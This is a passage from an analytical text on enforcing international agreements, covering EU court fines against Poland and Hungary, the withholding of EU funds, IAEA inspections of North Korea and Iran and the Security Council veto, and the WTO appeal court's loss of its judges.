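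States settle most cases before they reach the Court. This partly reflects obedience, but the Commission also chooses which cases to pursue, and it has taken far fewer states to court since the mid-2000s. The full procedure is also slow, which in the repeated game described earlier lets a state that cheats keep its gains for a very long time. The Commission sent Hungary its first formal letter about asylum law in December 2015, and the Court did not fine Hungary until June 2024.

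In urgent cases, the Court can order interim measures while it considers its judgment. The treaty does not mention penalties for disobeying such an order, but in 2017 the Court claimed the power to impose them when Poland was logging in the Białowieża forest. It threatened a penalty of at least €100,000 a day, and Poland stopped the logging.

### Collecting from governments that will not pay

Poland was less compliant in 2021. Its government, led by the Law and Justice party, had created a disciplinary chamber in the Supreme Court that could punish judges, and the Commission argued that the chamber was not independent. In July the Court ordered Poland to suspend it. Poland refused, and from 3 November it owed €1 million a day, according to the CJEU's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025). A Polish law abolished the chamber in July 2022. In April 2023 the Court decided that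 this had brought Poland much closer to compliance and halved the penalty. The penalty ended with the final judgment that June. Polskie Radio put the total at €556 million.

Poland never paid voluntarily, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds owed to Poland, a procedure known as offsetting. Poland challenged about €320 million of these deductions, arguing among other things that the penalty should have fallen as soon as the law changed. In February 2025 the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, rejected the challenge. It held that the Commission had to recover the full amount, because adjusting the penalty on its own would undermine the order that imposed it. A new Polish government blamed its predecessor but still planned to appeal, according to Notes from Poland's *EU court upholds €320m rule of law fine issued against Poland* (2025).

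Brussels can offset fines because it owes the states money, unlike the Confederation's Congress, which had to wait for the states to pay it. In Fortune's *332 million down the drain* (2025), the researcher Jakub Jaraczewski points out that Poland and Hungary both receive more from the EU budget than they pay in, which gives the Commission leverage. The Commission would have less leverage over a rich member that received little and could retaliate by withholding its contributions.

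A second Polish case tested whether the parties could cancel a penalty between themselves, the weakness Schelling saw in the house buyer's bet. In May 2021 the Court ordered Poland to stop mining lignite at Turów, near the Czech border, and in September it added a penalty of €500,000 a day. Poland kept mining. In February 2022 it settled with the Czech Republic, which had brought the case, and then claimed that the settlement had cancelled the penalties. The CJEU's *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal* (2026) reports the final ruling that a settlement between the parties can't cancel penalties that have already fallen due, and that even the judge who imposed them can lift them only for the future. The Commission kept about €68.5 million in penalties.

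Hungary's fine was larger. The Court had ruled in December 2020 that Hungary was unlawfully restricting access to asylum and removing migrants without the required safeguards. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay a lump sum of €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay. The legal commentary *Case C-123/22 Comm'n v. Hung. (CJEU)* calculates that the lump sum was over 191 times what the Commission had requested and the daily penalty over 61 times, which implies that it had requested about €1 million plus €16,000 a day.

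*Regarding the Execution of the Judgment of the Court of Justice* (Szabó, 2025) is a request for documents, published in early 2025 with a reply in which the Commission's budget department described the collection of the fine. Hungary had paid nothing and had reported no steps towards compliance. By then the Commission had demanded seven months of daily penalties. It had recovered three months of them and the lump sum, a total of €293 million plus interest. The fine had reached about €1.1 billion by the beginning of December 2026.

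Poland abolished its disciplinary chamber eight months after its daily penalty began, but the Commission had also made abolition a condition for about €35 billion in grants and loans from the Union's pandemic recovery fund, so the fine alone does not explain the change. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, kept his asylum rules until he lost power in 2026. He evidently thought they were worth the daily penalty, which came to €365 million a year, or roughly 0.2 per cent of Hungary's national income.

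His successor, Péter Magyar, did not end the dispute quickly either. Mediafax's *Premierul Ungariei cere UE să returneze amenzile pentru migrație și fondurile blocate* reports that in July 2026 he demanded the money back and predicted that Hungary would get it because the EU budget needs a unanimous decision. By December his party was hopeful of a deal to end the daily fine, while the Commission insisted on full compliance, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026). Two of the disputed laws were due to expire at the end of the year. The Court set the fine, but the Commission must judge in the first instance whether Hungary has done enough to stop it, so politics can still influence enforcement.

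### Withholding larger sums

The Union has applied far more financial pressure by withholding money. Under a 2020 regulation, the Council can suspend funds by qualified majority when a state's failings in the rule of law put the EU budget at risk. The Council suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary in December 2022, citing corruption and irregular public procurement. The Commission also withheld pandemic recovery money pending reforms. Some of the money had deadlines, and Hungary lost its claim to more than €1 billion at the end of 2025, its second such loss, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Europäische Union* (2026).

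Magyar had campaigned on a promise to get the money released. In May 2026, soon after he took office, he and the Commission agreed on the conditions for releasing €16.4 billion. The reforms include membership of the European Public Prosecutor's Office and a stronger anti-corruption authority (Pala, 2026, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*). The member states voted in October to release €4.2 billion of the suspended funds, and in November the Commission approved nearly €10 billion in recovery money. About €2 billion remained blocked over asylum, child protection law and academic freedom, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*.

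Withholding funds thus had a clearer effect than the fine, but only after an election. The withholding may have helped Magyar win, though voters had other complaints about a government that had been in office for sixteen years. The EU also began releasing Poland's frozen funds after the government there changed in December 2023.

A body that can withhold money can also trade it for something else. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion to Orbán's government the day before a summit at which he was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said that Hungary had carried out the required court reforms, but many members of the European Parliament suspected a bargain. The recovery money in November 2026 came the same day Hungary lifted a veto on further talks, as CursDeGuvernare's *Ultimele două clustere de negocieri pentru aderarea Ucrainei și Republicii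 Moldova, deschise* reports. The timing doesn't prove a trade, and Magyar had denied a link in May. But if other member states believe that vetoes bring in money, they have a reason to threaten more of them.

### The deficit rules

The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, for which Germany had pressed hardest, was meant to protect countries that share a currency from each other's borrowing. It enforces two limits from the earlier Maastricht Treaty: a government's deficit should not exceed 3 per cent of national income, and its debt should stay below 60 per cent or be falling towards it. If a state exceeds the limits, the Commission reports on it, but the Council decides whether the deficit is excessive, what the state must do about it and, for a euro country, whether to impose a fine. The treaty expressly bars the Commission from suing a state for running an excessive deficit.

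By 2003 Germany and France both had deficits of around 4 per cent. The Commission proposed a formal notice to each, the last step before sanctions. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. On 25 November the proposals failed to get a qualified majority, and the ministers put both procedures on hold. The Commission sued. In July 2004 the Court annulled the decision to put the procedures on hold, because the treaty did not provide for it, but ruled that the ministers had no duty to adopt the Commission's proposals. The governments loosened the pact the next year.

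After the debt crisis that began in Greece, the EU tried to make fines nearly automatic. Under rules adopted in 2011, a fine proposed by the Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it. Spain and Portugal were the first real test. Spain's deficit in 2015 was 5.1 per cent of national income against a target of 4.2 per cent, and Portugal had also missed its target. In July 2016 the ministers agreed that neither country had taken effective action, which exposed Spain to a fine of up to about €2 billion. Both governments asked for leniency. The Commission proposed fines of zero, citing the difficult economy and the reforms the two countries had already made, and the ministers did not overturn its proposal.

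The new voting rule had made it harder for ministers to block a fine, so the decisive choice moved to the Commission, which was no more willing to impose one. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said earlier that year that the Commission gave France leeway on its budget "because it is France". A 2024 reform cut the fine to at most 0.05 per cent of national income every six months, partly in the hope that a smaller penalty would be easier to impose.

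### Why votes by fellow governments are weaker

A minister who votes to fine another member state makes an enemy and gains little, and his own government may need that state's vote when its deficit rises. A judge does not face this exchange of favours. In the repeated game, the pact required patience, *d*, of at least 0.5 with no penalty, but only one third with a penalty of 1 that was sure to be imposed. If the penalty is imposed only with probability *q*, the pact holds when d ≥ (2 − q)/(4 − q). With a one-in-ten chance that colleagues will vote for the penalty, the threshold is 0.49, almost the same as with no penalty.

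The size of the majority required also matters, as does whether the offender has friends:

| Sanction | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for breaking EU law | The Court of Justice | Collected from Poland and Hungary against their will |
| Suspension of EU funds | A qualified majority of governments | Used against Hungary in 2022 |
| Fine for an excessive deficit, since 2011 | The Commission, unless a qualified majority objects | Set at zero for Spain and Portugal in 2016 |
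| Loss of voting rights | All the other governments must first agree that there is a serious breach | Not used against Poland or Hungary |

Poland and Hungary protected each other from losing their voting rights, since one ally is enough to block that sanction, but Hungary could not find enough allies to stop the suspension of its funds. A vote can therefore produce a serious penalty when the offender is isolated and the majority would rather not send it money. Voting is much less reliable against a large member, or when many members are breaking the same rule.

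The comparison is slightly unfair to the deficit rules, because a customs duty is easier to judge and reverse than a deficit. A recession can push a government over the limit against its will, and a fine then makes the deficit worse. Even an independent court would probably have struggled to enforce the 3 per cent limit in 2009, when most members exceeded it. But Germany and France were in no such crisis in 2003, and they escaped because too few other governments would vote against them.

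### Who has the last word

The Court of Justice claims the final say on European law, but some national constitutional courts hold that they can check whether the Union has exceeded the powers their constitutions allowed their governments to give it. In May 2020 the German Constitutional Court ruled that the European Central Bank had not shown its purchases of government bonds to be proportionate, and that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers by approving them. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part in the purchases unless the European Central Bank justified them within three months. The European Central Bank supplied documents, and the German government and parliament said they were satisfied. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them that December, after the government had formally affirmed the primacy of European law.

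Poland's Constitutional Tribunal went further in 2021. It declared parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, incompatible with the Polish constitution, and rejected the Court's interim orders on the Polish judiciary. The CJEU's *Rule of law* (2025) describes the Court's response. In a judgment of December 2025, it held that national courts may not decide the limits of the Union's powers by themselves and must refer any doubts to the Court of Justice. It added that Poland had joined the Union freely and could not use its constitutional identity to escape the shared values it had accepted. The Court also found that the tribunal was not an independent court, because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three of its judges and its president.

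A former Polish prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law rules EU court* (2025). *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (Jaraczewski and Pech, 2026) raises the opposite concern, that the Court might have been wrong to take such a body's rulings seriously at all. The judgment did not end the dispute in Warsaw. By autumn 2026 the tribunal was still refusing to seat four judges whom parliament had elected in March, and on 30 October it suspended its president and vice-president, which led to street protests, according to Fakti.bg's *EC urges Poland to ensure functioning of Constitutional Tribunal*.

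The German challenge left the system largely intact because the central bank could meet the court's demand. The Polish challenge was more dangerous because it came while the government was bringing judges under political control. National courts apply European law to citizens, so a government that controls those courts can block the Union's main means of enforcement, leaving the Union with only its budget as leverage.

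### Leaving the Union

A state that no longer accepts the rules may leave. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, in force since 2009, lets a member give notice and leave after two years even if the two sides have not agreed on terms. American states have no such right under *Texas v. White*. In a June 2016 referendum, 52 per cent of UK voters chose to leave. The British government planned to give notice on its own authority, but the UK Supreme Court ruled that Parliament had to authorise it. Britain gave notice in March 2017, obtained three extensions of the deadline and left on 31 January 2020.

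Leaving the Union was lawful but expensive. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumes that the country's productivity will in the long run be 4 per cent lower than if it had stayed, though nobody can directly observe what would have happened. Leaving also did not cancel old obligations. Britain agreed to pay its share of commitments the Union had made while it was a member. In 2022 the Court of Justice found that Britain, before it left, had let importers undervalue Chinese textiles and shoes, which reduced the EU budget's customs revenue. Britain paid about £2.3 billion to settle the case and finished paying three years after its departure.

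## Nuclear inspections and the UN Security Council

The European Commission can pursue a breach from the first warning letter to the collection of a fine. In nuclear arms control, one body detects breaches and another punishes them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for many proposals for AI inspections, sends inspectors to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it can do little to punish a government it catches. The United Nations Security Council decides on serious penalties, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

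The inspectors check whether states are keeping a promise they made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their arsenals. They promised in return to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material.

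The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that join it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and they built nuclear weapons. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check only particular facilities and items in those three countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In the five recognised nuclear powers, they check only selected facilities under voluntary agreements.

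### From an inspector to a binding order

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board agrees that a state has broken its obligations, it calls on the state to correct the breach and "shall report" the matter to the Security Council. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut technical assistance and suspend the state's membership privileges.

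The Security Council has fifteen members. A decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. These are the same five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. By joining the UN, a state agrees under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council can bind 193 governments, most of which have no seat on it. Under Chapter VII, once the Council finds a threat to peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force. States have given few international bodies this much authority, but a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. This is possible because the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully does not cover Chapter VII.

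Politics also affects the earlier steps, because the Board consists of governments. In 2004 it learned that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium to nearly weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance, so it did not report the case to the Security Council.

### How much material, and how fast

Inspectors need a threshold for how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, citing the Agency's glossary). This amount allows for manufacturing losses, so it is larger than a skilled bomb-maker would need. For plutonium it is 8 kg, compared with about 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb.

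The Agency also sets goals for how soon inspectors should notice a loss of material, based on how long a state would need to turn it into weapon components. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions behind these time estimates: the state already has every secret facility it needs, has tested its processes, and has built and assembled the non-nuclear parts.

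| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. By the Agency's own estimates, the goal of checking monthly is too slow for metal, because a well-prepared state could finish its components before the next check. The goals are better suited to reactor fuel, which a state must process before it can make components.

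Inspectors don't have to examine everything. Suppose a store holds *N* identical cans and a state would have to empty *r* of them to get a significant quantity. If the inspectors accept a chance *β* of missing the theft, they need to check about

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

cans at random. With 200 cans of 2 kg of plutonium each, the state must empty four. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can, *β* is 0.1, and the inspectors must check about 88. Large processing plants are harder, because the material is in powders and liquids that nobody can count. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

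All of these methods depend on inspectors knowing where the material is. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors found nothing wrong at the sites it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors much wider access. The inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it at a research centre they had been visiting for years. They also learned that in 1990 Iraq had begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from inspected reactor fuel and make a bomb. The war interrupted that programme.

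In 1997 the IAEA's Board responded by approving the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for hidden work as well as count declared material. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice, or other buildings at a site they are already inspecting at two hours' notice, and can swab surfaces for traces of uranium. More than 140 states have brought the Protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and a government planning to cheat has good reason to refuse it.

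### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium on several occasions and probably had more than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

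Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April 1993. In May the Council, with China abstaining, asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

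The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze. The freeze lasted until late 2002, when Washington accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 of its 90 days' notice in 1993. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, but the Council took no action.

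On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, and five days later the Council unanimously imposed sanctions. The inspectors had found the discrepancy within months, but the sanctions came more than thirteen years after the first referral. In the repeated game, if a round lasts a year and a cheat's gains continue for 13 rounds, the pact holds only if *d* is at least 0.95, compared with 0.5 if the response comes within a year.

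The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea grew heavier with each nuclear test. By the end of 2017, after six tests, the Council had banned most of the country's exports and capped its oil imports. China and Russia voted for all of these measures. The sanctions clearly hurt North Korea, but by then it had nuclear weapons and did not give them up.

Russian and Chinese support for sanctions on North Korea ended as relations with the West worsened. In May 2022 both vetoed new sanctions. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored the sanctions since 2009, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia was by then using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, and the panel had been investigating the shipments. The sanctions remain in force because lifting them would need a new resolution, which the United States could veto. Eleven governments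 set up their own monitoring team outside the UN, but it has no authority from the Council.

### Iran and the reversed veto

Iran joined the NPT in 1970, and its safeguards agreement dates from 1974. In 2002 an exile group revealed an enrichment plant that Iran had not declared. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran continued, the Council imposed sanctions between 2006 and 2010, and Russia and China voted for them. Iran still kept enriching, and the United States and the EU added much heavier measures of their own against its oil exports and banks.

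In 2015 Iran agreed with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent uranium-235 (weapons need about 90 per cent) and cut Iran's stockpile and number of centrifuges. The US government estimated that Iran would then need at least a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. This gave inspectors much more time to notice a breach and governments more time to respond. Under Security Council resolution 2231 (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), the earlier UN sanctions would end once the Council received an IAEA report confirming that Iran had carried out its first steps.

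The negotiators expected that Russia or China might later veto new sanctions, so they designed a "snapback" procedure that would restore the old ones by default. Any participant in the deal could report a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto. The EU had adopted a similar rule in 2011, under which proposed deficit fines took effect unless member states voted to block them.

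In May 2018 President Trump left the deal and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. Iran waited a year before exceeding them, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. China's delegate later argued, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, that American pressure had given Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. That pressure does not explain why Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, a level for which it had no convincing civilian use. But an inspected state also needs a credible promise that it will get the benefits of complying, and the inspectors could confirm Iran's compliance but could not secure those benefits.

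On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined in, bombing the enrichment plants. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the Agency withdrew its inspectors and that Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also left the Agency unable to say where the existing stock was.

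Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for an extension, according to the UN's *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat treated the old sanctions as back in force from 27 September.

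Snapback worked as a legal device, since neither Russia nor China could block it. But both deny that it took place, and the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records that the permanent members were still arguing in June 2026 about whether the sanctions existed. The negotiators had reversed the veto's effect only for the decision to restore sanctions, so the bodies that monitor the sanctions still needed Russian and Chinese cooperation. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed the renewal of the Iran expert panel despite eleven votes in favour, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the General Assembly debated the veto two weeks later, but the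 Assembly cannot overturn a veto.

Meanwhile, the Board had a duty to report the June 2025 finding to the Council but deferred it at successive meetings to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). An arrangement reached in Cairo in September 2025 was supposed to bring inspectors back, but Iran ended it after the Board passed a critical resolution that November (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A new war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026.

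The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), because Russia and China could block any action that followed. They could not block discussion, however, because no veto applies to procedural votes, and on 27 October the Council voted 11 to 2 to hear the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi.

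Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That contains up to 264.5 kg of uranium-235, or about ten and a half significant quantities of 25 kg each. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg of the enriched uranium is still at one site (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). IAEA guidelines require inspectors to check such material every month (Reuters, *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says*, 2025), but by November 2026 they had not seen it for seventeen months. The only plant they had inspected in the previous quarter was the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

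Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says the attacks have made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", and President Pezeshkian offered to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The safety concern is reasonable because foreign forces have bombed Iran twice in a year, but it is a weaker excuse for withholding written information about the uranium. Grossi told the Council that Iran had also kept inspectors out of all undamaged facilities except Bushehr, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

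### How much credit the regime deserves

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. In 2026 nine had them, and North Korea was the only one that had joined the NPT and then left it to build them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and let inspectors check the work. In 2025, by Grossi's account, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and the Agency drew conclusions about nuclear material in 179 states. Most of these inspections get no news coverage because the states are keeping their promises.

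The Council's response to the states that broke them is much less impressive:

| State | Board's report | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned it, having already ordered it to disarm after the Gulf War |
| North Korea | 1993 and 2003 | No sanctions until it tested a weapon in 2006 |
| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to disarm |
| Iran | 2006 | Sanctions from that December |
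| Syria | 2011 | No action |
| Iran | 2026 | No sanctions decision by December |

The Security Council can punish an offender only if no permanent member uses its veto to protect it. Permanent members' willingness to protect a state can change, as it did for North Korea and Iran, so a state considering a breach has to guess whether any of them will protect it years later. Permanent members can also veto measures against themselves. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 although inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and the Council could not punish it. Libya gave up its nuclear programme that year, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader. North Korea cited Libya's fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

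The small number of nuclear states is also weak evidence that the treaty works, because most of its members never wanted a bomb. Other pressures often determined whether those that did got one. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to stop their weapons work. Israeli aircraft destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry as civilian governments replaced military ones, then began inspecting each other's nuclear facilities. The inspections probably helped that settlement last, but they did not cause it.

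Inspectors have also missed most secret facilities until somebody else revealed them. Exiles exposed Iran's first enrichment plant, and intelligence services uncovered Libya's programme and Syria's reactor. The IAEA has done better with material it already knows about. No state is known to have built a bomb from material under continuing inspection. North Korea expelled the inspectors who were watching its spent fuel before it extracted the plutonium, so other governments had nearly four years' warning before its first test.

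## The World Trade Organization and the loss of its appeal court

The appeal court of the World Trade Organization (WTO) stopped working in December 2019 because the United States, while remaining a member, had refused to agree to new judges. No WTO member can veto a ruling in the way that five states can openly veto action by the Security Council, and after the WTO opened in 1995 its judges ruled repeatedly against the United States, the European Union and China.

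The WTO has 166 members, nearly all of them states. Each ratifies a package of treaties that limit tariffs, subsidies and other trade barriers, and may leave on six months' notice. Only members can sue, so a company that loses money to an illegal tariff has to persuade its government to bring a case, whereas the Dutch importer in *Van Gend en Loos* could go to court itself.

### From complaint to retaliation

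Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a panel's ruling took effect only if every government agreed, including the loser, and during the 1980s losers increasingly refused. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) reversed the default. A complaint begins with 60 days of consultations. If they fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, normally of three trade specialists. The defendant can object once, but at its next meeting the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every WTO member, sets up the panel unless all the members present agree not to.

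The panel's report becomes binding unless a party appeals or every WTO member rejects it. The Appellate Body, a standing court of seven people, three of whom heard each appeal, could uphold, change or reverse the panel's reading of the law. Its ruling was final unless every WTO member rejected it, which never happened because the winner would have had to agree.

A member that loses a case and cannot comply at once gets a reasonable period to do so, normally no more than 15 months. If it still has not complied by then, it must negotiate compensation with the winner. If the talks fail, the winner may retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The retaliation must equal the harm, and an arbitrator settles any dispute about the amount.

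If every stage runs on time, retaliation begins about two and a half years after the complaint, and it does not make up for earlier losses. President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel in March 2002. The United States lost its appeal in November 2003, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December. They had protected American steelmakers for 21 months, and the United States owed no compensation. In the repeated game, a three-year delay raises the threshold for *d* from 0.5 to 0.79.

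### What retaliation achieved

The dispute over beef hormones went through every stage of the WTO's dispute process. The EU bans meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States complained in January 1996, and two years later the Appellate Body held that the EU had not based its ban on a proper assessment of the risks. An arbitrator gave the EU until 13 May 1999 to comply, but it kept the ban. The United States claimed losses of $202 million a year, and the arbitrators allowed $116.8 million. In July 1999 the United States put duties of 100 per cent on European goods of that value, including Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard.

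The EU still did not comply. The sum was less than a tenth of one per cent of its sales to the United States, and much of the cost fell on cheesemakers who had nothing to do with hormones. American shoppers also bore some of it. If the duties stopped all the trade they covered, European exporters lost about $1.2 billion in sales over ten years. In a 2009 settlement, the EU agreed to admit a quota of hormone-free beef without duty. The United States phased out its retaliation by 2011, but the EU's ban is still in force.

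A bigger threat brought much faster compliance in 2015, when arbitrators allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate by about $1 billion a year against American rules on labelling meat by country of origin. Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork within two weeks. In a dispute over cotton subsidies, the United States instead paid Brazil, which had won the case, not to retaliate. From 2010 it sent $147.3 million a year to a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it paid another $300 million to end the case. Cotton farmers in West Africa, whom the subsidies also hurt, received none of this money.

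A small country can win a dispute and still have no effective way to enforce the ruling. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against the United States over online gambling, and in 2007 it gained the right to retaliate by $21 million a year. Tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt Antigua's own consumers, so the arbitrators let it suspend American intellectual property rights. It has not done so, and the United States has not complied with the ruling.

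Such standoffs are exceptions. Estimates of how often losing members comply usually fall between 80 and 90 per cent. These estimates include slow compliance, and researchers disagree about how to classify a government that rewrites a measure but keeps most of its effect. By November 2026 members had filed 646 complaints. The United States had brought 124 of them and the EU 114, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Governments would probably not have brought so many cases if they had expected losers to ignore the rulings.

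### How the court lost its judges

Members had made the adoption of rulings nearly automatic, but they still appointed judges by consensus, so a single formal objection kept a seat empty. Judges served four-year terms, renewable once. A government that opposed every appointment and reappointment could therefore empty a full bench in four years.

*The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021) traces how the American objections grew. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, the American judge. It opposed a Kenyan nominee in 2014 and blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang of South Korea in 2016, complaining about "abstract discussions" in his opinions. WTO members later filled his seat. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment, and from 11 December 2019 the court lacked the three judges it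 needed to hear an appeal. The last judge's term ended in November 2020, and President Biden continued to block appointments.

At a meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's appeal court. It was the 102nd such request, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

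### The case against the judges

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) set out its complaints, some of them about procedure, in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). The treaty allows an appeal to last at most 90 days, but after 2011 the judges routinely took longer. The report also objects that they finished cases after their terms had expired, reviewed questions of fact although they had authority only over law, gave opinions on points that the dispute did not require, and expected panels to follow their earlier rulings.

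The report also accuses the judges of inventing obligations, above all by banning "zeroing", a way of calculating how far a foreign company is selling below its home price. Suppose a company charges 100 at home and sells one unit in the United States at 90 and another at 110. On average it is not underpricing. With zeroing, officials count the first sale as 10 and the second as zero instead of minus 10. This gives a margin of 10 on sales of 200, which justifies a 5 per cent duty. The WTO's anti-dumping agreement does not mention zeroing, and it requires panels to accept a national authority's reading if it is one of several that the text permits.

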